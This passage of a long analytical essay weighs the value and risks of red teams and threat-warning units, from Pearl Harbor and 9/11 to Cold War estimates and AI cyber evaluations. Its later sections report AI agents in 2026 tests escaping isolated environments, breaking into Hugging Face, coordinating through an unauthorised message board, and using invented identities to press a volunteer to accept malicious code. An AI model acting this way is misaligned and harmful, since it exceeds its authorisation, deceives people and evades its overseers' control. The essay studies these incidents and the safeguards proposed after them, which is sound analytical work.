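The exercise looks more prescient in hindsight than it was, though. In 1929 the *Saratoga* had staged a similar mock raid on the Panama Canal, which nobody calls prophetic because no real attack followed. The 1932 raid used American ships and crews, so it could not show whether Japan could bring a fleet across the North Pacific undetected. It also left open whether torpedoes dropped from aircraft would work in a harbour only about 40 feet deep, a problem the Japanese solved in 1941, partly by fitting theirs with wooden fins. Yarnell had shown that carriers could surprise Oahu, but an officer could reasonably accept this and still doubt that Japan would attempt it.

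### The airport tests before September 2001

The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulated security at American airports, set up a red team after a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. The team tried to get mock bombs and weapons past security. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of its leaders, told the 9/11 Commission that the team had succeeded in up to nine out of ten tests.

The reports went to FAA managers. Dzakovic said the managers did little about the failures, discouraged the team from retesting airports that had done badly, and sometimes told airports that it was coming. He was a whistleblower in dispute with his employer, but in 2003 the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower complaints, reported that an official investigation had found gross mismanagement of the programme and a danger to the public.

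Warnings also came from outside the red team. Congress's auditors had reported in 2000 that screeners missed 13 percent of dangerous test objects in 1978 and 20 percent in 1987, and that their performance was still getting worse.

This is the best of these cases for the sceptics. The tests were recent, repeated and carried out on the very system that needed fixing, and they showed that the screening was bad without anyone having to guess at a foreign government's intentions. But the airlines paid for the screening and wanted it cheap and quick, so acting on the findings meant fighting the industry, and the red team had no power to make anyone do that. It also reported to the people responsible for the system it kept beating, who could safely ignore it.

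But better screening might not have stopped the attacks. The rules at the time allowed passengers to carry knives with blades under four inches, so the hijackers could have passed through a checkpoint that worked perfectly. The red team was mainly looking for failures to catch bombs and guns. *Reflections on Readings 911*, a CIA article, gives a similar caution about the famous failure to put two of the hijackers on a watchlist. The 9/11 Commission thought that doing so would probably not have prevented the attacks by itself.

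The more important mistake was assuming that hijackers wanted to negotiate. In 1999, FAA analysts had imagined a suicide hijacking but judged it unlikely because it would give Osama bin Laden's followers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. According to Schmitt, a contributor to a book on the future of American intelligence, the 9/11 Commission nevertheless saw the core analytic failure as a lack of imagination. Airline crews also learned to cooperate with hijackers and wait for negotiations, which had been sensible advice for decades. The red team could have challenged the assumption by playing hijackers who meant to die, but its job was to test checkpoints and baggage checks.

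### Israel in October 1973

Israel knew a good deal about how Egypt would attack. Ashraf Marwan, an aide to Egyptian President Anwar Sadat who secretly worked for Israel's Mossad, had supplied plans for crossing the Suez Canal. Israeli soldiers could also see Egyptian and Syrian forces massing.

Israel's military intelligence did not think this meant war. It believed Egypt would not attack until it had the long-range bombers and missiles to strike deep inside Israel, and Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis later called this view "the conception". It rested on good evidence, some of it from Marwan, but it went out of date in late 1972, when Sadat decided on a limited war to seize a strip of land beside the canal, within range of his own anti-aircraft missiles.

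In early October 1973 a junior intelligence officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote that the supposed Egyptian exercise might be cover for a real crossing. His superior did not pass the paper on, but the senior officers who shared the conception might well have dismissed it anyway.

American analysts made the same mistake, although they had no Israeli superiors to please. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) reproduces several of their reports. In the interagency watch report of 4 October, they called major hostilities "unlikely for the immediate future". In the CIA's daily bulletin of 6 October, the day the war began, they argued that an attack made little sense for Egypt and would be suicidal for Syria's president. This was mirror-imaging again. Sadat did not need to defeat Israel, because even a limited success could break the diplomatic deadlock.

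There had also been a false alarm in May 1973, when the chief of staff, David Elazar, took the threat of war seriously and military intelligence did not. According to a note in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Elazar lost so much credibility that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and he failed to sway his colleagues in October, when he was right. Sadat later claimed that he had staged the May alarm. If that is true, an enemy can cause alarm fatigue with fairly little effort.

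Leaders' incentives make this worse. A former American intelligence officer, writing in The Cipher Brief, points out that leaders face visible, personal consequences for acting on a mistaken warning, but can share the blame with the whole institution if they ignore a correct one. The officer sees the same pattern in the slow response to the warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

The danger was less obvious at the time than it looks now. Egypt had held large exercises before without attacking, and forecasts of "no war" had been right for years, including in May, when the more alarmed general was wrong. A footnote in Betts's article quotes a retired British Foreign Office researcher who said he was "only wrong twice" in denying every forecast of war from 1903 to 1950.

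These events fit Dahl's theory. On the night of 5 October, Marwan told the head of Mossad that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day. The warning was specific and came from a trusted source, and within hours the government began calling up the reserves. The war started on the afternoon of 6 October, before most of the reserves could reach the front.

### The devil's advocate office and the Hamas plan

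Israel responded by setting up a small office for dissent within its military intelligence service. The office is nicknamed *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". Its officers write papers arguing against the prevailing assessment and can send them straight to the head of military intelligence and to senior decision-makers.

The United States tried to set up something similar in the mid-1970s and failed. Marchio thinks the lessons nevertheless helped to bring about later efforts, such as the CIA's Red Cell, created after the attacks of September 2001. In October 1973 William Colby, then head of the CIA, told Henry Kissinger that analysis needed an automatic challenge to the consensus. "Everyone wants a challenge mechanism," his staff noted that December, and they predicted a quarrel about the details. Most of the managers they interviewed for a proposal in 1974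 opposed a formal arrangement. Some said that playing a role would push the advocate into increasingly extreme positions. One asked what a policymaker should do with a second opinion that the analysts had no reason to believe. The staff admitted in the proposal that managers generally preferred the versions least likely to have any real effect.

Israel's office was better placed, with experienced officers and direct access to top leaders. It still depended on others taking seriously the disagreement it was assigned to voice, and it did not prevent the surprise of 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel and killed about 1,200 people.

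Israel had a copy of Hamas's plan for the 7 October attack more than a year before it happened. The New York Times reported in late 2023 that the document, which Israeli officials code-named Jericho Wall, ran to about 40 pages and gave no date for the attack. It described what Hamas later did: a barrage of rockets, drones to disable the cameras and remote-controlled guns along the border, and then gunmen crossing in large numbers by paraglider, on motorcycles and on foot.

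The document circulated widely among military and intelligence leaders, who concluded that an attack on this scale was beyond Hamas's ability. The newspaper could not establish whether Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had seen the document. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, warned that Hamas had just held a day-long exercise that closely matched the plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza praised her analysis but called the scenario imaginary. Her warning made no difference, although it was specific and correct. She gave it sincerely, as part of her ordinary job, so it wasn't the artificial dissent that Betts worried about.

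The colonel's view was part of another fixed concept. Israeli leaders believed that Hamas was deterred and would rather govern Gaza, with money from Qatar and work permits for residents, than fight another war. Hamas had reinforced this belief by staying out of fighting between Israel and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in 2022 and again in May 2023. Israel also trusted its expensive border barrier. The army's own inquiry, published in 2025, found that the army had prepared for a ground attack through at most eight points on the border, while Hamas had more than 60 routes.

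Hindsight makes this signal look clearer than it was, though less so than the others. Armed groups write ambitious plans that they never carry out, and a plan with no date can't justify keeping an army on full alert for a year. But the July exercise was new evidence that Hamas was building the ability Israeli officers thought it lacked, and it should have changed at least that part of their assessment. Grabo held that an extraordinary build-up of forces is often the best single sign of an enemy's intentions, since few states would go to such trouble for nothing.

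### What a test attack could have changed

A test attack is valuable because it can change how people read later evidence, though it doesn't help them guess when the real attack will come. Yarnell's raid was as good a demonstration in a quiet week of 1935 as in the first week of December 1941. If a test persuades the officer who puts an attack at 1 in 20,000 that the true figure is nearer 1 in 200, the same two signs that would have left the officer's estimate at 1 percent now raise it above 50 percent. This answers the claim that another source helps little, but only if the officer accepts the result and keeps believing it.

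Israel in 2023 is the case where an offensive unit might have helped most. Its officers had enough evidence of the plan but needed to test their belief that Hamas couldn't carry it out. They could have given a small team some commercial drones and asked it to disable surveillance along a stretch of the border. If the team had succeeded, it would have exposed a fault in the army's own equipment, which commanders could have repaired without first agreeing about Hamas's competence or intentions.

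An institution that has evidence of a weakness may still not repair it. The FAA had hundreds of pages of evidence about weaknesses at airport checkpoints and mostly left the checkpoints as they were. The Pentagon began repairs within weeks of the Eligible Receiver 97 exercise, but it was fixing its own networks, whereas the FAA's managers would have had to make the airlines pay. AI units are usually in a position more like that of the FAA's managers, because the repairs they call for would have to be paid for by someone else.

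## The case that offensive units exaggerate or create the threat

Anyone asked to pay for repairs will want to know whether the danger is as serious as the offensive unit claims. Critics argue that people whose job is to find threats have good reasons to overstate them, and that their research may produce weapons, knowledge or accidents that would not otherwise exist.

A unit can overstate a threat without anyone lying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its members expect ten times as much blame for missing an attack as for raising a false alarm. It is then in their interest to warn whenever they put the chance of an attack above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. At exactly that level, ten out of 11 warnings would be false alarms. This could still be good policy if a missed attack harms the public ten times as much as a false alarm. It becomes exaggeration when officials conclude from the warnings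 that an attack is likely, and a unit whose budget depends on their concern has little reason to correct them.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. American intelligence agencies then forecast how many of these intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviets would deploy. The forecasts convinced many Americans that there was a "missile gap", a large and growing Soviet lead.

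The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* describes how the forecasts changed. By September 1961 the agencies had much better information, and the national estimate in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) lowered the figure for the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. That was still too high, since the Soviets had deployed their first type of ICBM on only four launchers, all at one site, according to a later estimate published by the Office of the Historian.

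| Forecast made | By | Soviet ICBMs expected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | Air Force | 500 in 1960 | 2 at the end of 1960 |
| Late 1957 | CIA | 100 in 1960 | 2 at the end of 1960 |
| Early 1960 | CIA | 36 at the end of 1960 | 2 |
| Early 1960 | CIA | 100 by mid-1961 | About 4 |

The United States never had fewer ICBMs in place than the Soviet Union during these years.

The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles bought in response, made the highest forecasts. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, and their intelligence chiefs backed the smallest of three possible Soviet programmes in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* from 1960. Each service's forecast therefore suited its budget, and the Army and Navy may have come closer to the truth partly for that reason. Politicians also gained from high forecasts. John F. Kennedy,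 running for president in 1960, preferred the Air Force's numbers to the lower ones he heard from President Eisenhower's officials.

The evidence that these interests caused the error is weaker. Greg Thielmann, a former intelligence official, writes in the Arms Control Association article that it is hard to reach firm conclusions about anyone's motives, and he gives other explanations. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The forecasts also gave the number of missiles the Soviets could build, which readers took for the number they would build. It was January 1960 before Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that it was now getting an estimate of what was probable. According to a talking paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), the estimates of 1957 to 1960 contributed to the crisis but did not cause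 it.

British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence as the Americans and forecast Soviet ICBMs more accurately, so the evidence alone does not explain the American forecasts. But the British forecasts of shorter-range missiles were poor.

### Albert Wohlstetter's count

The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought that critics had drawn the wrong lesson from the missile gap. In two 1974 articles for *Foreign Policy*, he compared 51 forecasts that defense secretaries had given Congress in the 1960s with what the Soviets later deployed. Most of the forecasts gave a range. In 42 of the 51 cases, or 82 percent, the Soviets deployed more than the highest number forecast.

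In 1965, for example, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said publicly that the Soviets were not trying to build a strategic force as large as the American one. By about 1970 they had more ICBMs than the United States.

A critic in The New York Review of Books said the previous 20 years showed "quite the reverse" of what Wohlstetter claimed, and that the Soviet threat had rarely exceeded the estimated worst case. The two were partly counting different things. Wohlstetter's series started after the missile gap, so it left out the worst overestimates, and it counted missiles and bombers without measuring their quality. Still, 42 of its 51 forecasts were too low, which shows that threat assessors don't always exaggerate.

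By the 1970s the forecasts had become too high again. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), some intelligence analysts projected that the Soviet Union would have as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, but it had fewer than 7,000. A plausible explanation is that analysts embarrassed by an error in one direction lean too far in the other. If so, an official can't correct for exaggeration by, say, halving every number a threat assessor produces.

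### Team B

Wohlstetter's articles helped persuade President Ford's intelligence advisers to demand an outside check on the CIA. In 1976 the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, let three panels of outsiders, known as Team B, see the same secret evidence as the CIA's analysts and write competing estimates. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet strategic aims. Its organisers chose members who already took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the CIA did.

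Team B is a good test of what happens when people are appointed to find a danger that others have missed, although it was not an offensive unit in the sense used here. It challenged an estimate rather than attacking a computer network.

| Team B's claim | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|
| The Soviets might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | They had about 235 |
| They might already have a way of finding submarines without using sound, although nobody had detected one | No such working system came to light |
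| Their missiles were more accurate than the CIA thought | The CIA's own figures later proved too high |
| CIA analysts wrongly assumed that Soviet generals thought about nuclear war as Americans did | Largely correct |

The submarine claim is the most worrying because the panel treated a lack of evidence as a possible sign that the Soviets had hidden the system well, so no search could have proved the claim wrong. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, later concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimates were mistaken, and that its specific corrections always made the threat look larger.

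Team B's complaint about mirror-imaging has held up better. Warsaw Pact plans that became public after the Cold War assumed heavy use of nuclear weapons. They support the view that Soviet officers prepared seriously to fight a nuclear war, but not Pipes's stronger claim that Soviet leaders believed they could win one. The exercise might have been more useful with a third team that thought the CIA too pessimistic. A Senate committee complained in 1978 that Team B had represented only one segment of opinion.

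### GPT-2 and Mythos

An AI company has a further motive, since a warning that its product is dangerous also advertises the product as powerful.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version. It said people could use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Many researchers accused the company of seeking publicity, and some objected that they could not check its claims without the model. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own version, which took about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

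The warning about GPT-2 looks like a false alarm, though when OpenAI withheld the full model in 2019, it described the decision as an experiment in how to release such models and admitted that others could reproduce the work. Propagandists later used AI-written text, but they used much better models. GPT-2 was therefore a reasonable guide to the kind of misuse that was coming, but it gave little reason to expect that misuse in 2019.

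Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview in April 2026 drew the same accusation. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* mentions the suspicion that such announcements are "a strange new form of marketing hype". Its columnist, who discloses being engaged to an Anthropic employee, therefore asked outsiders for their views. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called the company's plan to give defenders early access "really necessary", and expected open-weight models to catch up at finding flaws in about six months. Some of the column's other support is less independent because it comes from participants in Anthropic's programme, who were sharing $100 million of free use of the model. One of them, Cisco, sells security products.

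Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, said in April that Mythos could "break into almost any computer on Earth". In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he withdrew the claim and put the chance that it was true at about even. Finding serious flaws in a system does not prove that the model can combine enough of them to get in, and iPhones are very hard to attack remotely. The exaggeration was Wiblin's and went further than Anthropic's published evidence, but a company that gains from such coverage has little reason to ask for a correction.

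Wiblin also gives evidence that the warning had a real basis. Security fixes to the Firefox browser rose from 25 in January to 423 in April, and Wiblin roughly estimates that both Mythos and the software built around it made a large difference. Anthropic had also published cryptographic fingerprints of its reports on flaws that it was keeping secret. A fingerprint reveals nothing about the report, but once the flaw is repaired and the report is public, anyone can check that the two match, so the company would be caught if it had invented its findings. Britain's AISI, which sells no models, reached broadly similar but more measured conclusions. Epoch AI, a research group, later found a real jump in the ability to build attacks but an unclear gain in the ability to find flaws.

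In late September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing repairs at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Critics can take this as a sign that the threat was exaggerated, and Anthropic's supporters can say the repairs worked.

Commercial incentives can also lead companies to understate a threat. A finding that delays a release costs the developer sales, so a company may gain from dramatic talk about AI in general and from mild findings about the model it plans to sell next month. Warnings also differ in how much they cost the company that gives them. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview for a time, whereas OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2 to hold back. Giving up those sales does not prove that Anthropic was right, but it makes it less likely that the warning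 was simply marketing.

### The secret biodefence projects

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times revealed three secret American projects that recreated parts of biological attacks in order to understand them. In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested copies of a small Soviet germ bomb. In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to find out whether the American vaccine would protect against it. In BACUS, a Pentagon agency assembled a small germ factory from equipment on open sale to learn whether anyone would notice, and used it to produce only harmless bacteria.

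These are sensible questions for a defender, and the BACUS team answered theirs without making anything dangerous. But the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing biological weapons. It allows work on germs for protective purposes, and critics argued that this exception does not cover bombs. Officials replied that the copies were incomplete and the purpose was defensive. The United States had also left the projects out of the yearly declarations that members make to reassure one another.

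The arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker asked in a 2004 article for *Arms Control Today* whether research meant to defend against biological weapons did more harm than good. He worried most about projects that create new dangers in order to study them. The germs or the knowledge could leak through theft, accident or a disloyal employee. Other governments might suspect an offensive programme and start their own. Germs can also be modified in so many ways that the researchers would probably not guess which one an enemy would choose, so the country could take these risks and still prepare for the wrong attack.

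Milton Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel made a related argument in *Biodefense Crossing the Line*, about a biodefence centre that the Department of Homeland Security was planning. Leonard had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, and Spertzel had run United Nations inspections of Iraq's biological programme. They thought the centre's work would cover so many of the steps in making a weapon that it could amount to the development that the convention bans. If American intelligence found another country doing the same work in secret, they argued, it would conclude that the country had a weapons programme, since outsiders have to guess the intent from the capability they can see.

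There is historical evidence for both sides. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States gave up its own in 1969, so American restraint did not lead the Soviets to hold back. But some Soviet scientists later said their superiors had told them the Americans were secretly continuing, which is the kind of suspicion Tucker feared.

The best evidence of the danger from insiders came within weeks of the newspaper's report, when somebody posted letters containing anthrax that killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before facing trial. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. Even if the FBI was right, Ivins worked on vaccines, so the case is an argument against keeping dangerous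 germs in laboratories at all, not specifically against recreating an enemy's weapons. Nobody has shown that anything leaked from Clear Vision, Jefferson or BACUS.

AI units can usually answer the charge of creating the threat better than the biologists could. Developers build new models to sell them, so the capability would exist even if nobody tested the models for misuse. But the testers remove a model's safeguards, give it attack tools and tell it to break into something. In the summer of 2026, models in such tests attacked real targets.

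### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model used only internally, could build cyberattacks. Some of the tests were the ExploitGym tasks on which Mythos Preview had done so well. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' true capabilities and had isolated the test from the internet.

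The agents escaped the isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible, and that OpenAI said five days later that the AI was its own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating for several days through a message board that nobody had authorised.

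*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords. The agents were trying to complete the evaluation, and the company found no intent to harm anyone.

As the sceptics would have predicted, OpenAI already had the warnings it needed about an attack by its own models, but the people who ran its tests to give early warning of AI attacks missed them. In May, a team noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue.

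The company also found that it may have taught the models some of this behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings when the proper tools did not work, and the training sometimes rewarded results they got that way. This supports the charge that the work creates the hazard, although ordinary training is as much at fault as misuse testing.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models. Martin counts four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) whose models reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by simple means such as using exposed passwords.

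### The British institute's accident

The British government's unit had an accident within days. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which staff ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Staff counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to approve the code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

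AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, because a real attacker would have it, whereas the models at OpenAI had escaped. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some runs had a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible to complete within its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs without it. The unauthorised behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic three days later and stopped every run within about an hour.

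AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. It also argues that it exists to surface this kind of behaviour. That is a fair defence of the finding, since nobody had seen a model deceive real people so persistently without being told to, but a weaker defence of the method, because the volunteer had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

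Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators asked whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the models. A stunt at OpenAI would have brought the company legal trouble. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it, and California sued it in November over at least 80 escapes from its testing environments.

### What the pauses cost in warning

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its accident. About two months later, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that most of the work could resume that week.

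AISI measured earlier in the year that open-weight models match the cyber skills of closed ones after four to seven months, so a two-month delay uses up 29 to 50 percent of that interval. In the invented hospital case, if the warning had come two months later, the repairs would have ended on 1 December instead of 1 October. The unit expected gangs to have an equally capable model by 1 December at the latest, so the hospitals would have been exposed for up to three months, and would have had no margin even if the gangs had got the model on that last date.

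The harm from the real pause is harder to judge. The AI Security Institute's publication list includes assessments of the cyber capabilities of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 between April and July, but no new ones from the time of the incident report until at least late October. The institute did publish a study in September of how often GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission in simulations, and it may also have given private warnings.

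Some of the gap had another cause. Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. Access returned after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). So even without an accident, AISI would probably have been unable to test the models before their release.

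If testers pause while developers keep building, the testers fall behind. A pause in testing reduces early warning less when the developer stops too. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after its monitors caught a research model getting limited internet access through a configuration error. During the pause the company learned less about what its models could do, but the models were not improving.

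### The safeguards that defenders propose

Defenders of offensive work mostly want to continue it but make it safer. Before resuming its riskiest tests, AISI tightened its control of internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and changed how it designs them. Its staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in its cyber tests. They also check that the agent can solve the task in the intended way, since an agent facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a forbidden way to complete it.

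EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its research models without live internet access. The company also does offensive work on its own defences by having teams of models try to break out of the test environment. If a frontier research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. Staff can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. OpenAI does not claim that its test environments are impossible to breach, and the September incident happened after it had begun to strengthen them.

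These controls can make a test less realistic. A criminal's agent will have access to the whole internet, so a unit that cuts off access may underestimate how dangerous a model is. AISI hopes to avoid this by controlling which parts of the network an agent can reach. A unit could also build copies of the outside services an agent might attack, but a capable agent may notice that they are fake and behave differently.

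In biology, the Department of Homeland Security set up a group to review whether its projects complied with the treaty. The reviewers belong to the department, so this does little to reassure a foreign government. AISI has said it will work with METR, an independent evaluator, on an outside review of its accident. That review will come after the event. In *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Muncaster (2026) quotes a warning from Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that detecting an incident afterwards "will not be enough".

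During Eligible Receiver 97, an NSA lawyer approved every step the red team took. Nobody can do that for an agent that takes thousands of steps in a night, so the unit has to decide beforehand what the agent may touch, and enforce those limits with software. It also has to decide again for each new model, because AISI's rules had been adequate for the models it tested before.

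## The case for judging attackers and defenders together

An offensive unit mostly measures what an attacker can do, however carefully it controls its agents. Advocates of net assessment object that this doesn't show how much danger people are in, because the danger also depends on the defenders. Bracken (2006), in *Net Assessment*, explains that "net" has the same meaning as in a company's net profit, which is revenue minus costs. On this view, an offensive unit's results are like a revenue figure from which costs have not been subtracted.

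The method took shape in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which Andrew Marshall, a former RAND analyst, directed from November 1973 until January 2015. The think tank CNAS (2025) traces the office to an agreement between Henry Kissinger and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, who wanted independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union. It had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, much of which went to outside contractors.

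### How the office worked

Marshall was reluctant to define net assessment. Bracken, a Yale professor who worked with the people who did it, calls it a practice, with skills that improve through use.

The staff began an assessment by choosing a competition, such as the standoff between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in central Europe. They looked for important questions that others had neglected. Bracken was at a Pentagon briefing in the 1970s where the strategist Herman Kahn claimed that his institute had the world's experts on how to end a nuclear war. When challenged, Kahn said that he had put two junior people on the question for a couple of days, and that this was more thought than the whole Defense Department had given it.

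The staff then compared trends over decades. In the mid-1980s China had almost no missiles facing Taiwan, and 20 years later it had more than 800. The change in any one year was small, so an analyst who asked each year whether China was about to attack could have missed the buildup.

They also looked for asymmetries, or differences in how the two sides compete. Bracken's example is General Motors, which in the 1970s watched Ford and Chrysler because they worked much as it did. It then lost customers for 30 years to Toyota and Nissan, which ran their factories and parts inventories quite differently.

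Another habit was to study how each side's bureaucracy behaved. Soviet weapons money went disproportionately to design bureaus with political connections or prestige, so analysts who assumed that every new weapon was part of a careful plan against the United States misread Soviet strategy.

The office usually diagnosed the problem and left the choice of strategy to the officials it advised. Marshall once told Donald Rumsfeld to think of the rivalry with the Soviet Union as a game of chess, but never told him what moves to make.

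### Two well-known judgements

In the mid-1970s the CIA estimated Soviet defence spending at 6 to 8 percent of the country's output. It roughly doubled this figure in 1976, and Marshall thought even the new one was too low. The share matters because it depends on the economy as well as the army. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army costs 15 units a year. That is 15 percent of output in an economy of 100 units, but 25 percent in an economy of 60. An analyst who only counted tanks would miss that the country with the smaller economy will struggle much more to answer a rival's build-up.

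Marshall was probably right that the burden was heavier than the official estimates. The last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, later wrote that military spending had been about 20 percent of output, though Soviet statistics were too poor to establish the exact figure. Two of Marshall's former staff, Andrew Krepinevich and Barry Watts, suggest this work may have been his most important contribution in the last decade of the Cold War.

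The National Interest's *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* (2014), a hostile review of their book, points out that by the mid-1970s the CIA's own publications showed that the Soviet Union would not become the leading economic power. Marshall also wrongly believed that the Soviets used their strategic resources more efficiently than the Americans did. In 1972 he described the arms competition as "for planning purposes, endless", and the Soviet Union collapsed 19 years later. He seems to have been better at estimating the burden than at working out what it meant for the rivalry.

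Marshall's other famous judgement was that precision weapons would change warfare. Soviet military writers had argued in the 1970s that new technology was bringing a revolution in war. His office took up the idea and finished its first assessment in July 1992, after American guided weapons had done well in the Gulf War. The edition from the defence think tank CSBA describes the assessment as speculative, based on very little classified information and untypical of the office.

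In *RMA Update*, a 1994 memo from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Marshall expected the revolution to take another two or three decades. He admitted that "what is lacking is a vision of the end state". In the 1920s, by contrast, some officers had already described fairly well how armies would use tanks and aircraft.

The forecast was right about the weapons. About 8 percent of the munitions that American and allied aircraft used in the 1991 Gulf War were guided, compared with about two thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Marshall was less good at predicting which wars the United States would fight. A review in The National Interest says that his preoccupation with high technology and China led him to ignore terrorism before September 2001, and that his ideas encouraged Rumsfeld's enthusiasm for high-tech warfare, which didn't help with the occupation of Iraq. The review also argues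 that China has done what weaker powers have always done against stronger ones, rather than carry out the revolution Marshall had in mind. But an office that looks 20 years ahead will miss some nearer dangers, and Marshall's interest in China looks better now than it did in 2001.

### An influence that nobody can measure

Critics also doubt that the office changed many decisions. It produced about 25 full assessments in four decades, and by 2014 the government had declassified only one, from 1992. Eliot Cohen, a former State Department official, told The New York Times (2025) that some of the office's work went to "only one or two consumers". The National Interest's reviewer searched the memoirs of the defense secretaries Marshall had served and found two mentions of him, one perfunctory.

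Silence in memoirs is weak evidence, since former secretaries can't freely discuss secret papers. But the office habitually avoids making recommendations, which makes its influence even harder to trace. Some of its warmest admirers also depended on its money. Krepinevich and Watts worked at CSBA, which reportedly received almost $3 million a year from the office, about 40 percent of CSBA's budget. By comparison, anyone can check that the Pentagon began fixing its networks within weeks of Eligible Receiver 97.

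An office is easier to close when its value is hard to prove. On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to reassign the staff of its Office of Net Assessment and cancel the office's contracts, according to a memo obtained by Breaking Defense (*Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). *Pete Hegseth shutters Pentagon office that helped military leaders plan* (Lubin, 2025) relays a claim that the closure would save more than $20 million a year. Bertuca reported the same day, in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (2025), that the Pentagon's spokesman said it would rebuild the office "in alignment with the department's strategic priorities".

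In October 2025 the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it. In a June record of its senior officials, the Department of Defense (2026) still listed both the office and the director's post as disestablished, and it listed no director after James Baker, who left on the day of the order. Both can be true, because the record covers senior posts and might omit a smaller office with a more junior head. The office therefore probably survives with less money and less access to the secretary.

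### What an attack score leaves out

Net assessors prefer simple models that officials can follow, and a simple one explains their objection to a purely offensive unit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers find ten usable flaws a month in a group of hospitals' software, and the hospitals repair each flaw an average of three months after attackers find it. About 30 flaws are then open to attack at any time (ten a month times three months). A new AI model then lets the attackers find flaws three times as fast.

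| Situation | Flaws attackers find each month | Months to repair each | Flaws open at any time |
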